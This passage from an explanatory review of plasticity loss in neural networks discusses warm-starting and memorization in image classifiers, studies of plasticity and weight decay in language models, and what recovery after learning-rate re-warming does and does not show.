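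The distinction is not absolute, because a network can have features useful mainly for recognizing particular training images. To show that such features cause the gap, researchers would have to measure both how much the network has memorized and how well it generalizes.

Some papers name memorization as the cause without this evidence. Liu and Mou write that Ash and Adams' result indicates that the network is "memorizing without learning robust representations", and they describe shrink-and-perturb as a way to reduce memorization. But Ash and Adams measured training speed, gradients and accuracy, which can't show whether a network has memorized examples or learned poor features. Their warm-started ResNet-18 also classified 74% of unseen CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 10% for guessing, so much of what it had learned did generalize.

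Liu and Mou also tested whether plasticity loss depends on how abruptly tasks change. On the random-label tasks, they gradually changed each image's label from the old class to an even spread over all the classes, then to the new class. On other tasks, they blended the images or mixed examples from the old and new tasks. Gradual changes substantially reduced plasticity loss. They argue that a small change moves the bottom of the current basin only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. But the blended labels also discourage extreme confidence, which could by itself help later learning.

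### Plasticity in language models

Plasticity loss can also occur without any change of task. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights (not counting those that represent individual tokens) on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle through the languages, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss on held-out text fell, and discarded it. Vietnamese was not in the cycles and every copy had the same amount of training on it, so the speed at which the loss fell is a fairly direct measure of how the earlier training affected later learning.

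Training on other languages at first helped most of the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The decline started after one cycle in the two smallest models and after seven in a model with 83 million weights. The fitted relation is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline starts. It predicts a decline after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion weights. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the eight languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes aren't necessary.

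Weight size again did not track the decline consistently, and neither did the share of nearly inactive units. In a model with 106 million weights, average weight size fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after the decline had begun. In a model with 53 million weights, it rose while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer and repeated the learning-rate warm-up at the start of every task, and plasticity still declined. This is consistent with the re-warming results in image classifiers, because each warm-up only returned the learning rate to its previous constant value, and the experimenters did not hold the weight norm fixed.

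Weight decay during pretraining can make a language model easier to adapt. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights, changing only the weight decay, and then fine-tuned them on other tasks. Models trained with more than the usual decay of 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning, even in some cases where they were worse before it. For example, a model with 1 billion weights had a pretraining loss of 2.609 when trained with a decay of 0.1 and 2.706 with a decay of 1.0. The higher loss means the correct next token got about 9% less probability, on geometric average, but the model trained with a decay of 1.0 did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

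Unlike most work on plasticity, this study measured something related to memorization. For one group of models, Han and colleagues compared the finished model's loss on its training text with its loss on new text. The difference shrank steadily as weight decay increased, which suggests that models trained with stronger decay had memorized less. Stronger decay also simplified some of the attention matrices and made information easier to read from the internal signals with a linear classifier. Any of these changes could explain the better fine-tuning. The decay was constant throughout pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what changing it partway through would do.

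Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, use "warm start" differently, to mean building a larger model from a smaller trained one. They multiply the old weights by 0.4, fill the added positions with zeros and add noise everywhere. This speeds up training most reliably when the new model is twice the size of the old one, and the advantage over random weights shrinks with longer training. Their method also did better than one designed to preserve the small model's outputs exactly. As in the experiments with image classifiers, weights that preserve a network's current outputs are not necessarily the best starting point for further training.

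### What recovery after re-warming shows

When re-warming the learning rate closes the warm-start gap, this shows that the harm from the first round of training was reversible and that the size of the updates mattered. Lyle and colleagues' fixed-norm networks are good evidence of both, because they reached the control group's accuracy only when the learning rate rose again.

If test accuracy recovers after the learning rate is raised, the larger updates could have erased memorized examples, or they could have replaced features that were too crude for the full dataset. Recovery therefore doesn't show that the earlier solution was memorized. A failure to recover wouldn't rule out memorization either, because the new peak learning rate might have been too low.

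An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by training a network on half of CIFAR-10 and leaving those images out of the second round. One branch would re-warm the learning rate and the other would keep it low. In both, the experimenter would compare the loss on first-round images with the loss on images the network had never seen. If re-warming works by erasing stored examples, the gap between the two losses should close as test accuracy improves. If accuracy improves but the gap remains, the stored examples were probably not limiting the network's accuracy.
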